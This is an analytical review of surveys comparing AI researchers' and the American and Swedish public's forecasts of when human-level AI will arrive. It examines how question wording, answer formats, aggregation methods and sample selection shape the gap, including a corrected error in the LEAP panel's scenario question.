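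Zhang and colleagues combined the gamma curves by taking the median of their shape numbers and the median of their scale numbers, then drawing one curve from the two. Adamczewski took the median probability in each year. In the example, both methods give Cem's curve and a date of 15 years. Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. If one person's probability drops from 1% to 0.1% while another's stays at 10%, the ordinary mean of the probabilities falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the odds method's result falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. He had to give up the odds method because many respondents had typed 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can decide the result for the whole group.

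For the 50% date of HLMI, though, the choice of method has made little difference. The averaged 2016 curve crosses 50% in 2061, the median of the individual forecasts was 2057, and Zhang and colleagues' method gives 2058. In their 2019 data, the averaged and median methods also gave nearly the same date. The choice of the gamma curve matters even less. Some people's fitted curves were badly off. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that passed exactly through everyone's answers, the group's curve barely changed.

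### The same questions for researchers and the public

None of these experiments included the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed both researchers and the public, but on a different subject. In May 2024, 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults answered identical questions in both formats. They estimated when an AI system would have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. This is different from the ability to do human jobs, and a machine might have either one without the other.

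| Median answer | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has it now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year in which it is 10% likely | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year in which it is 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year in which it is 90% likely | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never happens | 10% | 25% |

The two groups' 50% dates were the same. When the team fitted a curve to each person's answers, it found no significant difference between researchers and the public, or between the two formats. The format result is odd, because the format has reliably shifted forecasts of HLMI.

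Giving everyone the same question does not always remove the gap. Walsh's groups also had the same question, and their answers were more than two decades apart. Training in machine learning gives a person little special knowledge of consciousness, so the researchers may have had no advantage on that question. Dreksler and colleagues also ran their survey about six years after the other two. Their result does count against the idea that lay people name early years for anything to do with AI.

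The table also shows that the late end of such forecasts depends on how the question is asked. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would *never* have subjective experience, and anyone who believes that cannot be 90% sure that AI will have it by any particular year. Yet people who had to name a year for 90% typically wrote 2075, because they could not answer "never". For 2100, the public looks more doubtful than the researchers in one format and more confident in the other.

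### What this does to the two gaps

Differences in wording or arithmetic can't have produced the gap of 22 to 26 years in Walsh's survey, because his experts and his readers had the same definition and the same answer boxes, and their medians were calculated the same way. The boxes make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't favour either group.

The same words could still have led the two groups to think about different things. Before they reached the question about HLMI, everyone in Walsh's survey had sorted 70 occupations by whether they were at risk. Grace's respondents expected full automation to take much longer than HLMI, which suggests that thinking about particular occupations can push a date back by decades, perhaps because hard cases come to mind. A robotics researcher may well have thought of more hard cases than a newspaper reader did. Nobody has tested this on the public,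 and any such effect would come as much from a difference in knowledge as from wording.

Zhang and Dafoe's 35-year gap is easier to break down, because there the groups did answer different questions. Part of the gap comes from how the answers were averaged, since the median researcher's date was 2057 and the median American's was about 2028, a difference of 29 years. The looser definition might account for up to another 12 years of it if the 2019 follow-up is a good guide, and for none if the main 2019 survey is. Together, the averaging and the definition could reduce the gap to about 17 years. The two years between the surveys hardly matter, because the researchers' date moved so little before 2022.

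Question format, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller, because only the public's date rests entirely on fixed-year questions. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 24 years for the two formats combined. If the proportion was the same in 2016, the researchers' 45 years would have been about 64 on the public's format, and the gap would have been 54 years. A comparison within one country would also have widened the gap. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed only Americans, and Grace and colleagues found that in 2016 researchers with a first degree from North America put HLMI 74 years away, compared with 30 years for those with a first degree from Asia.

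The largest recorded wording effect comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. It does not affect either comparison, because Zhang and Dafoe asked both of their groups about tasks and Walsh asked all groups about professions. If the American public's forecast for tasks were compared with the researchers' forecast for every occupation, the public's date would be about 110 years earlier.

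The known effects of wording and arithmetic could account for perhaps half of the 35-year gap, but correcting for all of them might just as easily leave it unchanged or widen it. A reasonable range for the gap is 17 to 54 years, which is too wide to quote a single figure. The public's date is the earlier one throughout that range.

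## What else could make experts expect a later date?

Any part of the gap that wording and arithmetic can't explain must come from differences between the people who answered. The usual explanations are that experts know the obstacles, that the public extrapolates from headlines and overrates current AI, that the date depends on whom a survey counts as an expert, and that researchers have learned to be cautious.

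Researchers have tested only two of these explanations. They have checked whether members of the public who know more about AI give later dates, and several surveys show how much the date depends on which experts are asked. Polls from 2026 show what Americans think AI can do now, but they were taken eight or nine years after the gap first appeared. The explanations based on headlines and on caution remain untested.

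### Knowing the obstacles

The most natural explanation, which Walsh offered, is that experts know more than the public about the obstacles. He wrote that robotics and AI still struggled with manipulation, common-sense reasoning and understanding natural language, and that the public needed to hear more about these problems. Someone who has spent a year trying to make a robot arm pick up a wet glass has a fair idea how far the robot is from doing a kitchen porter's job. But Walsh did not ask his respondents why they chose their dates, so the list of obstacles is his own.

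Language is no longer much of an obstacle. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to look for information and that 38% of employed adults use them at work, mostly by typing ordinary sentences. Common sense is largely no longer an obstacle either, at least in conversation. Current chatbots routinely ask the kind of common-sense questions that Zhang and Dafoe gave as their example of a task for HLMI.

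AI has struggled longest with handling physical objects. In mid-2025 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked its experts an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI and grouped the answers under seven headings. These included made-up information, shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding, missing long-term memory and limited robotics, but not language understanding. The experts raised robotics even though the question was about cognition.

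If the obstacles explain the late dates, researchers should have given earlier dates as the obstacles fell. They did so in Grace's surveys, where the date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2042 in 2024. This is weak support for the explanation, because anyone impressed by ChatGPT would also have given an earlier date, whether or not they had thought about obstacles.

Other comparisons fit this explanation badly. Roboticists should know the difficulty of manipulation better than anyone, yet the dates given by Walsh's roboticists and AI researchers were only four years apart, and his answer options were too coarse to show a difference that small. In the 2025 panel, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made similar forecasts, although many of them have never built an AI system. In 2016, the forecasts of researchers with first degrees from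 Asia and from North America differed by 44 years. That gap can hardly come from knowing different obstacles, since both groups published at the same conferences.

Müller and Bostrom came closest to a direct test. Before asking their experts for dates, they asked which research approaches on a list would contribute most to HLMI. They did this partly to make people think about what building it would involve, and partly to see whether those who thought machines would need bodies, for instance, expected to wait longer. They found no link between the experts' views on the approaches and the dates they gave.

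The answers to that first question also show how little the experts agreed about the route to human-level AI. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked, and the most common choice was cognitive science, at 48%. Artificial neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware later led to the chatbots of the 2020s, but in 2012 and 2013 fewer than 40% of respondents chose each of them.

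A researcher can also know exactly what problem remains and still be unable to predict when it will be solved. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, separate "grind", which is work that gets done with enough money and effort, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can forecast grind reasonably well, but insight is much harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open since the nineteenth century. They thought its age suggested that a proof was not close. They wrote that forecasting AI may be harder still, because the Riemann hypothesis was clearly stated, while nobody knew which ideas AI was missing.

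They add that experts do best when they quickly learn whether their guesses were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. Grace and colleagues were a little more hopeful in 2017. They granted that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study. But they pointed out that long-term progress in fields like computer hardware and solar energy had been remarkably regular, and thought AI experts might be able to use similar trends.

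### Do people who know more give later dates?

If knowing more about AI leads people to expect a later date, better-informed members of the public should give dates closer to the experts'. Three surveys can be used to check this, though each measures something other than knowledge of AI.

In the 2018 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the 195 people with a degree in computer science or engineering gave HLMI an average chance of 69% by 2068, compared with 81% for the other 1,805. The difference was smaller for earlier years, at 67% against 71% by 2038 and 48% against 55% by 2028. All three differences are in the direction the explanation requires, but they are small. For 2028, the two groups were about seven points apart, while the public and the researchers were some forty points apart. The two public groups' answers also overlapped a good deal.

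A degree is a rough measure of expertise in AI, so this test might understate the effect of expertise. It might also reflect some other trait of graduates, such as a habit of avoiding answers near 100%. That could explain why the difference was largest for 2068, the year for which most people gave very high answers.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed a random sample of adults in Sweden in 2024. Of the 4,046 people invited, 1,026 answered. They rated their own knowledge of AI on a four-point scale from none to very good, then said whether each of six developments would happen and, if so, how soon. The researchers expected knowledge to matter more for the timing than for whether people believed in a development at all.

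People's self-rated knowledge was almost unrelated to when they expected computers and robots to be able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, the development closest to HLMI. The correlation was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was also close to zero for unemployment, democracy, living standards and medicine. People who rated their knowledge higher gave somewhat later dates only for superintelligence beyond human control, with a correlation of 0.14.

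Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that expertise goes with more conservative timelines for advanced AI, but one weak result out of six is thin evidence for that. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent tests of relationships that don't exist would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. The correlations also leave out everyone who thought a development would never happen, which was 72% of those who answered the question about all jobs. Knowledge may have influenced who ended up in that group. On the survey's other five questions, people who rated their knowledge highly had 2.8 times the odds of being among the optimists rather than the sceptics, who expected little from AI, good or bad. So in Sweden, self-rated knowledge went mostly with a belief that AI would matter.

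Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Presumably some of them have learned a lot about AI and others have only heard it mentioned more often.

The LEAP team used past accuracy instead of self-ratings. It knew how accurate many of its public panelists had been because they had taken part in earlier forecasting studies. The team wanted to rule out careless or confused members of the public as the cause of the differences between public and expert forecasts, so it correlated each person's past error with their AI forecasts on each question.

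The correlations ran from −0.2 to 0.27, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. The less accurate forecasters expected faster progress in particular uses of AI, like drug discovery and driverless taxis, while the more accurate ones expected faster progress in AI investment and AI companions. The team concluded that neither group systematically expected more progress. These results concern forecasting skill and care, which someone can have without knowing anything about neural networks, so they do little to support or weaken the explanation from technical knowledge. They do suggest that sloppy answers from the public are an unlikely cause of the gap, at least in 2025.

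### Headlines and single feats

A person who can beat professionals at poker can usually also hold a conversation and cross a road, so a reader who hears that a computer has beaten poker professionals may assume that it has those abilities too. Later headlines about mammograms or dogfights may strengthen that impression. Researchers know that each of these programs does only one thing.

This is plausible, and Walsh's survey, with its article about poker, would be a clear example. But nobody has tested it by randomly giving half of a sample the poker article and the other half a different one, then asking both groups for a date.

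The indirect evidence points the other way. While Fors Connolly and colleagues were collecting answers, the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to scientists behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the news got a great deal of attention. If people generalised freely from a single feat, this was their chance. About 83% of the Swedes did expect AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, but only 28% thought that machines would ever do all jobs as well as people. Most of them could admire what AI did for medicine without concluding that it would soon do everything. (The wording may have helped, since researchers also give much later dates when they have to think about whole occupations.)

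People can now also judge AI from their own experience, not just from headlines. In 2017 hardly anyone outside the field had used an AI system that seemed capable of much. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 American citizens, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creative questions. If headlines had been inflating expectations, regular use might be expected to lower them, but the poll gives no sign of that. It can't show that use raises opinions either, because people who think highly of AI are also more likely to use it.

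### What the public thinks AI can do now

The public may have expected human-level AI sooner than experts did because it thought AI was already further along. Someone who believes that machines can already do half of what people do will naturally give an earlier date for the rest.

In 2026, Americans still thought AI was worse than people at every task that Gallup and Bentley University had also asked about in 2023. Both surveys asked whether AI does each task better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, but most of those points went to "about the same" rather than "better". The share who said "better" rose only for homework help, from 26% to 29%.

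YouGov asked a vaguer question, whether AI can currently *think* better or worse than the average person, and got a more generous answer.

| AI compared with people at | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in general | 33% | 29% |
| Questions that need factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that need complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Questions that need creativity | 25% | 37% |

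Americans evidently distinguish between these abilities, and they don't clearly overrate AI in any of their answers. A current chatbot knows far more facts than the average person, but fewer than half of Americans said so. If anything, the public seems to underrate the technology.

When asked about thinking in general, Americans put AI ahead of the average person by 4 points, which is close to a tie because the poll's margin of error is about 4 points. They put AI ahead of Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, but much of those larger leads comes from supporters of each party rating the other lower, which has little to do with AI.

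None of this settles what people thought in 2017 and 2018. Walsh did not ask his readers what computers could already do, and neither Gallup nor YouGov reports when the people it polled expected human-level AI. Americans may well have overrated AI in 2018, when it could do much less, and kept the same opinion while AI improved to match it. Testing that would require a poll from those years that asked the same people what AI could already do and when they expected it to reach human level.

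### Which experts?

Müller and Bostrom's experts gave almost the same date for a 50% chance of human-level AI as the readers in Walsh's survey. Walsh attributed this to the many delegates from artificial general intelligence conferences among the experts. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, whose answers can be compared to test this explanation.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
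|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates at two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh gives the delegates' response rate as 64% and takes it as a sign of enthusiasm. Müller and Bostrom's explanation was that the delegates knew them. They had hosted both conferences in Oxford in December 2012, announced the survey there, and sent it out about ten days later. Müller had also organised the philosophy conference, but more than a year before the invitation went out. Most of the highly cited authors had probably never heard of either man. In Greece, Müller and Bostrom couldn't get individual addresses and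 had to write to a mailing list. The response rates fall in roughly the order of how well each group knew the senders, so they are weak evidence of how keen each group was on AGI.

The delegates still gave earlier dates than anyone else and made up 42% of the replies. Without them the overall date would probably have been close to 2050. The mix of respondents can therefore explain about ten of the 21 years between Müller and Bostrom's experts and Walsh's AI researchers. The other eleven years are less certain because Walsh's answer options covered such wide ranges of years.

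People who refuse to answer could distort the result in the opposite direction. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied that "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If others like him also refused, the published date is too early. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophers and the most-cited authors and pressed them by email to reply, and three did. The two from the most-cited group gave dates that average out at 2025, 25 years earlier than that group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry, but 25 of the 28 did not reply.

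*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the same concern about all expert surveys, because optimists about AI may be more likely to enter the field and to answer questions about it. If so, the gap in 2017 between the forecasts of the public and those of experts as a whole was larger than Walsh measured.

Oren Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people, so he ran his own poll in 2016. Most respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it had honoured for at least a decade or so of significant work, and 41% replied. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat.

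Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, though he worried a good deal about the risk. He and Dafoe argued that the results were what one would expect from Bostrom's figures, and the arithmetic supports them. Superintelligence can't arrive before human-level machines do. Someone who gives human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2050, as the median most-cited author did, must therefore give at least an even chance that superintelligence arrives in 2050 or later. In 2016 that meant ticking "more than 25 years". Bostrom had written that his respondents put too little probability on late dates. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and said that they still differed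 on the details.

So Etzioni's poll doesn't show that the Fellows were more sceptical than the experts Müller and Bostrom had asked. A better example of a sceptical group is the people who voted at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, held fifty years after the meeting there that gave the field its name. In unpublished results that Müller and Bostrom obtained, 41% of the 123 voters said the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence was more than 50 years away, and another 41% said machines would never do so.

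One often-repeated result suggests that expertise makes no difference to these forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 published predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950 and compared the 62 by experts with the 33 by non-experts such as journalists and amateurs. In both groups, the most common forecast was 16 to 25 years from the date it was made, which accounted for 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others. They concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable.

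The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published dataset had no column for who was an expert. The split of 62 and 33 came from a column for how each prediction was made. One of its eight options, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the split. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

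| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

When the predictions are grouped correctly, AGI researchers are the most optimistic, as Walsh suspected, and other AI researchers are much less so. In the last row, people outside the field expected AI latest of all, the reverse of what Walsh found. But these people had published predictions, and someone who writes about AI to argue that it is impossible is not much like a reader filling in a questionnaire. Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The table doesn't show what the public thought, but it does show that "non-expert", like "expert", can cover very different groups of people.

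### Caution after the winters

AI "winters", the collapses in funding that Walsh warned about, could also explain the experts' later dates. Researchers whose field once lost its funding after promising too much may be wary of doing so again, and a date late in the century is a safe answer.

Nobody has asked researchers whether memories of the AI winters affect their answers, and the circumstantial evidence is thin. If those memories made people cautious, the oldest researchers should be the most cautious. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors were senior and older than the average academic, but their 50% date was the same as the Greek association's and their 90% date was 23 years earlier. The two groups had only 29 and 26 people, however. Both the Fellows and Müller and Bostrom's experts also answered anonymously, so any caution in their answers would have to come from habit rather than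 fear of losing a grant or a reputation.

Researchers also have incentives to give early dates. Armstrong and Sotala describe a popular theory that experts like to put AI 15 to 25 years away because this makes their work sound relevant, yet nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. A rival theory is that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

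Even if caution did shape the dates, it need not be a bias. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s, and a researcher who knows that record has good reason to add some years. But caution can also be mistaken. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

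## Do experts still expect a later date than the public?

In 2017 and 2018, experts gave later dates for human-level AI than the public did. Since 2025, the most careful comparison of the two groups has come from LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in the same month. On most questions with a measurable answer, its public respondents expect less from AI than its experts do. But polls that simply ask when "AGI" or "human-level AI" will arrive still get very early dates from the public.

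### Who is on the panel

LEAP's experts are meant to be the people policymakers would consult. The Forecasting Research Institute listed highly cited AI scientists, researchers with top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 280 of the 4,013 people listed, or about 7%, completed at least one survey. Others joined in other ways, such as through a recommendation from someone already invited. The first three waves, in 2025, had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

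The low response rate left room for bias, and the sample showed some. Among the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute's main results did not change when it gave less weight to experts with ties to effective altruism and more to those at leading labs. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as being tired of questions about AI.

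Taking part in LEAP takes more effort than answering most surveys. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median member of the public spent 29. Experts receive about $167 a survey and members of the public $8, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. Every question comes with a rule for settling the answer, so that the institute can judge accuracy. Panellists also see background information and, where there is one, a recent figure. For example, before forecasting how much of Americans' working time generative AI would assist in 2030, they saw an estimate that it already assisted 2%.

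### Where the public expects less

To compare the groups, the institute used the 14 questions on which it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant more progress in AI. It left out employment because unemployment could rise or fall as AI improves. Panellists had answered many of the 14 questions for several different years, often giving a low, a middle and a high estimate for each, which made 68 forecasts. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable in the other 9%.

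| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in robotaxis, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same share of drug sales, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

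The last row gives the average answer and the others give the median.

The 71% measures how often the public's forecast was lower, not how much lower. The institute also found that the two groups' answers overlapped a lot. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public roughly 58% of the time. On robotaxis, the middle half of experts gave central forecasts between 10% and 40%, and the middle half of the public gave forecasts between 5% and 29%.

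The 68 forecasts are also not independent. Nine of them came from the drug question, which had three estimates for each of three years. The public was higher on all three estimates for 2027 and on the low estimate for 2030, but lower on all three for 2040. So one question accounts for four of the 14 forecasts in which the public expected more progress.

The drug forecasts also differ in how fast they grow. The public's middle estimate is higher than the experts' for 2027 but lower for 2040. Between those years, the public's estimate grows sixfold and the experts' grows nearly sixteenfold.

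Superforecasters' predictions did not always fall between those of the experts and the public. They were indistinguishable from the experts in 69% of the forecasts and expected less progress in 26%. But the median superforecaster expected robotaxis to make only 8% of trips in 2030, below even the public's forecast, and AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales in 2040, far above the experts' forecast. A low forecast alone therefore doesn't show that someone knows little about AI or forecasts carelessly.

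Later waves have mostly repeated the pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth wave, from November and December 2025. The public expected the world's largest data centres to have 83 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, and the experts expected 92. However, the median member of the public expected three companies with no more than five full-time employees to each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2031, while the median expert expected this by the end of 2032.

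*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a much wider gap in the ninth wave, in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, who evidently expect less harm from AI as well as less from it in general.

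Experts and the public are also moving apart. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" like the credit card, level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and the public widened from 0.68 to 0.81 of a level in nine months.

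### The panel's date for AGI

None of these questions is about when machines will match people across most work. The closest is a question about AGI in LEAP's eighth wave, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on that agreement. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

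Without that assumption, the experts' 25%, 50% and 75% dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 become dates for a 20%, 40% and 60% chance. On a straight line between the last two, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. (This treats the median answers as if one person had given them all, which may not be true of anyone on the panel.)

LEAP's experts did not give an earlier date than the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, who gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2047. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, but a system that is excellent at law, accounting and design would still fail it if it were poor at one desk job. The panel would also have to notice and agree that the system had passed. Economists and policy researchers who don't follow every release could take a year or two to be convinced, and a forecaster who expects that should add the delay to the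 date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave gives no AGI date for the public. Its closest figure is for software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, which the public expected AI to manage seven years later than the experts did. The public would therefore probably give a later AGI date too, but this figure doesn't prove it. The public's forecast for tiny companies worth $10 billion, which also depends on AI replacing many kinds of human work, was a year earlier than the experts'.

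### A share of votes is not a probability

One result in the first three waves seemed to contradict the rest. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the average member of the public 26%. If so, the public thought the most dramatic outcome slightly more likely than experts did, even though it expected less from AI on most measurable questions.

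But LEAP had asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world around them. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (titotal, December 2025) points out that a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability.

Two invented panellists show the difference. Eli is certain that AI in 2030 will fall somewhere between the moderate and rapid descriptions, and he expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, so he answers 25%. Fay thinks there is a one-in-four chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. She could answer 25%, the average weighted by probability, or 0%, the result she thinks most likely. Eli's answer may therefore equal or exceed Fay's, even though only Fay sees any chance that most panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

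The institute changed the wording in the white paper and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. In the corrected text, the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute also said its main findings stood, which is fair, because the scenario question is only one of the 14 used in the general comparison.

The correction matters more for the puzzle of the optimistic public, because the 26% is the average person's guess at how a panel will vote. Someone who expects little from AI but thinks expert panels are easily impressed would give a high answer. The three-point difference was already small, and it is now hard to treat as evidence of what the public itself expects.

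Nobody can measure whether progress was "rapid", so the institute asked about a future vote, which can be counted. This lets it score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. The AGI question in the eighth wave also relies on a future vote, but it asks for the *probability* that a majority will agree, so its answers can be read as chances.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involves a good deal of progress, and rewording does not fix this. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A commenter under titotal's post noted that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, did not expect such robots until mid-2032. The commenter suspected that LEAP's panellists would have given lower forecasts if the question had started from a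 lower baseline. The instructions asked people to choose the nearest match, so a sceptic could still choose "slow", but a sceptic shown three descriptions of an advancing technology may take the middle one as the moderate view.

### Surveys in which the public still says "soon"

Other surveys still show the 2017 pattern, with experts expecting a later date than the public. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies attitudes to AI and other non-human minds, asked American adults how long various kinds of AI would take to arrive. The median answer was two years for AGI (2025) and five years for human-level AI (2028). Conference authors surveyed later that year expected machines that could do every task to arrive about two decades after the public's date for human-level AI.

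The Sentience Institute did not define either term, and the two answers are hard to reconcile. AGI normally means AI whose abilities are at least as broad as a person's, so it could hardly arrive three years before human-level AI. Some respondents may never have seen the abbreviation. Others may have had something like ChatGPT in mind, which was then a few months old and could already talk about almost anything.

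Undefined terms can't be the only reason the public gives early dates. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, defined each level of AI in its 2025 public poll, and respondents still gave early dates.

The 2024 Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues fits less well with these two, because 72% of those who answered the question about machines doing all types of jobs thought it would never happen. Any typical date from this survey describes only the minority who expect it to happen, and may well be early because it leaves out everyone else. Counting everyone who answered, the median answer is "never". That is later than the median date of any expert group, and closer to the public's view in LEAP than in the American polls.

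A poll that asks only whether an outcome is likely can make the same people look both confident and sceptical about AI's future abilities. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo about several possible futures. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 64% thought it likely that AI would be able to do any intellectual task a human can. But 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving and never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people could no longer control it.

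These shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have agreed with more than one statement. At least 24% of the sample thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too intellectually advanced to control. Someone could hold both views, for instance by expecting AI that is no smarter than a person but runs very fast and in millions of copies. It seems more likely that many people agreed with each statement that sounded plausible as they came to it. A headline writer could cite one figure from the survey as evidence that Americans expect human-level AI, or another as evidence that they don't.

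### Why the surveys disagree

Comparing the same poll with LEAP shows how much the form of a question can affect the public's answers. In the poll, 53% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The median member of the public in LEAP gave only a 35% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, a threshold that destroying humanity would easily meet. The two questions differ in their deadline, so someone could expect AI to destroy humanity after 2050 without causing that much harm before then. But few people are likely to have expected this, so most of the difference probably comes from the answer format. The poll asked people to tick a box, while LEAP asked for a number that the panel might later score.

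LEAP's questions also give people a current figure to start from. A person who has just read that generative AI assists 2% of working hours is unlikely to answer 60% for 2030. Someone who is asked when AGI will come, with no definition and no figure, can only go by the tone of the news. The lack of a starting point could explain why the public gives early dates in ordinary polls. But providing one also casts some doubt on LEAP's result. People who know little about a subject tend to stay close to a number they have been shown, so the public's low forecasts may partly reflect the 2% on the screen. Experts have more reason to move away from it. LEAP's published comparison does not separate this tendency from low expectations.

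The surveys also differ in whom they ask. Most of LEAP's public participants had already stayed with the institute's earlier research projects, some of which lasted weeks. The institute then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with no education past high school, because its first round had too few of them. After reweighting, the group has the right mix of ages and parties, but its members have had far more practice with probabilities than the typical poll respondent. That practice may have taught them that dramatic changes usually take longer than expected.

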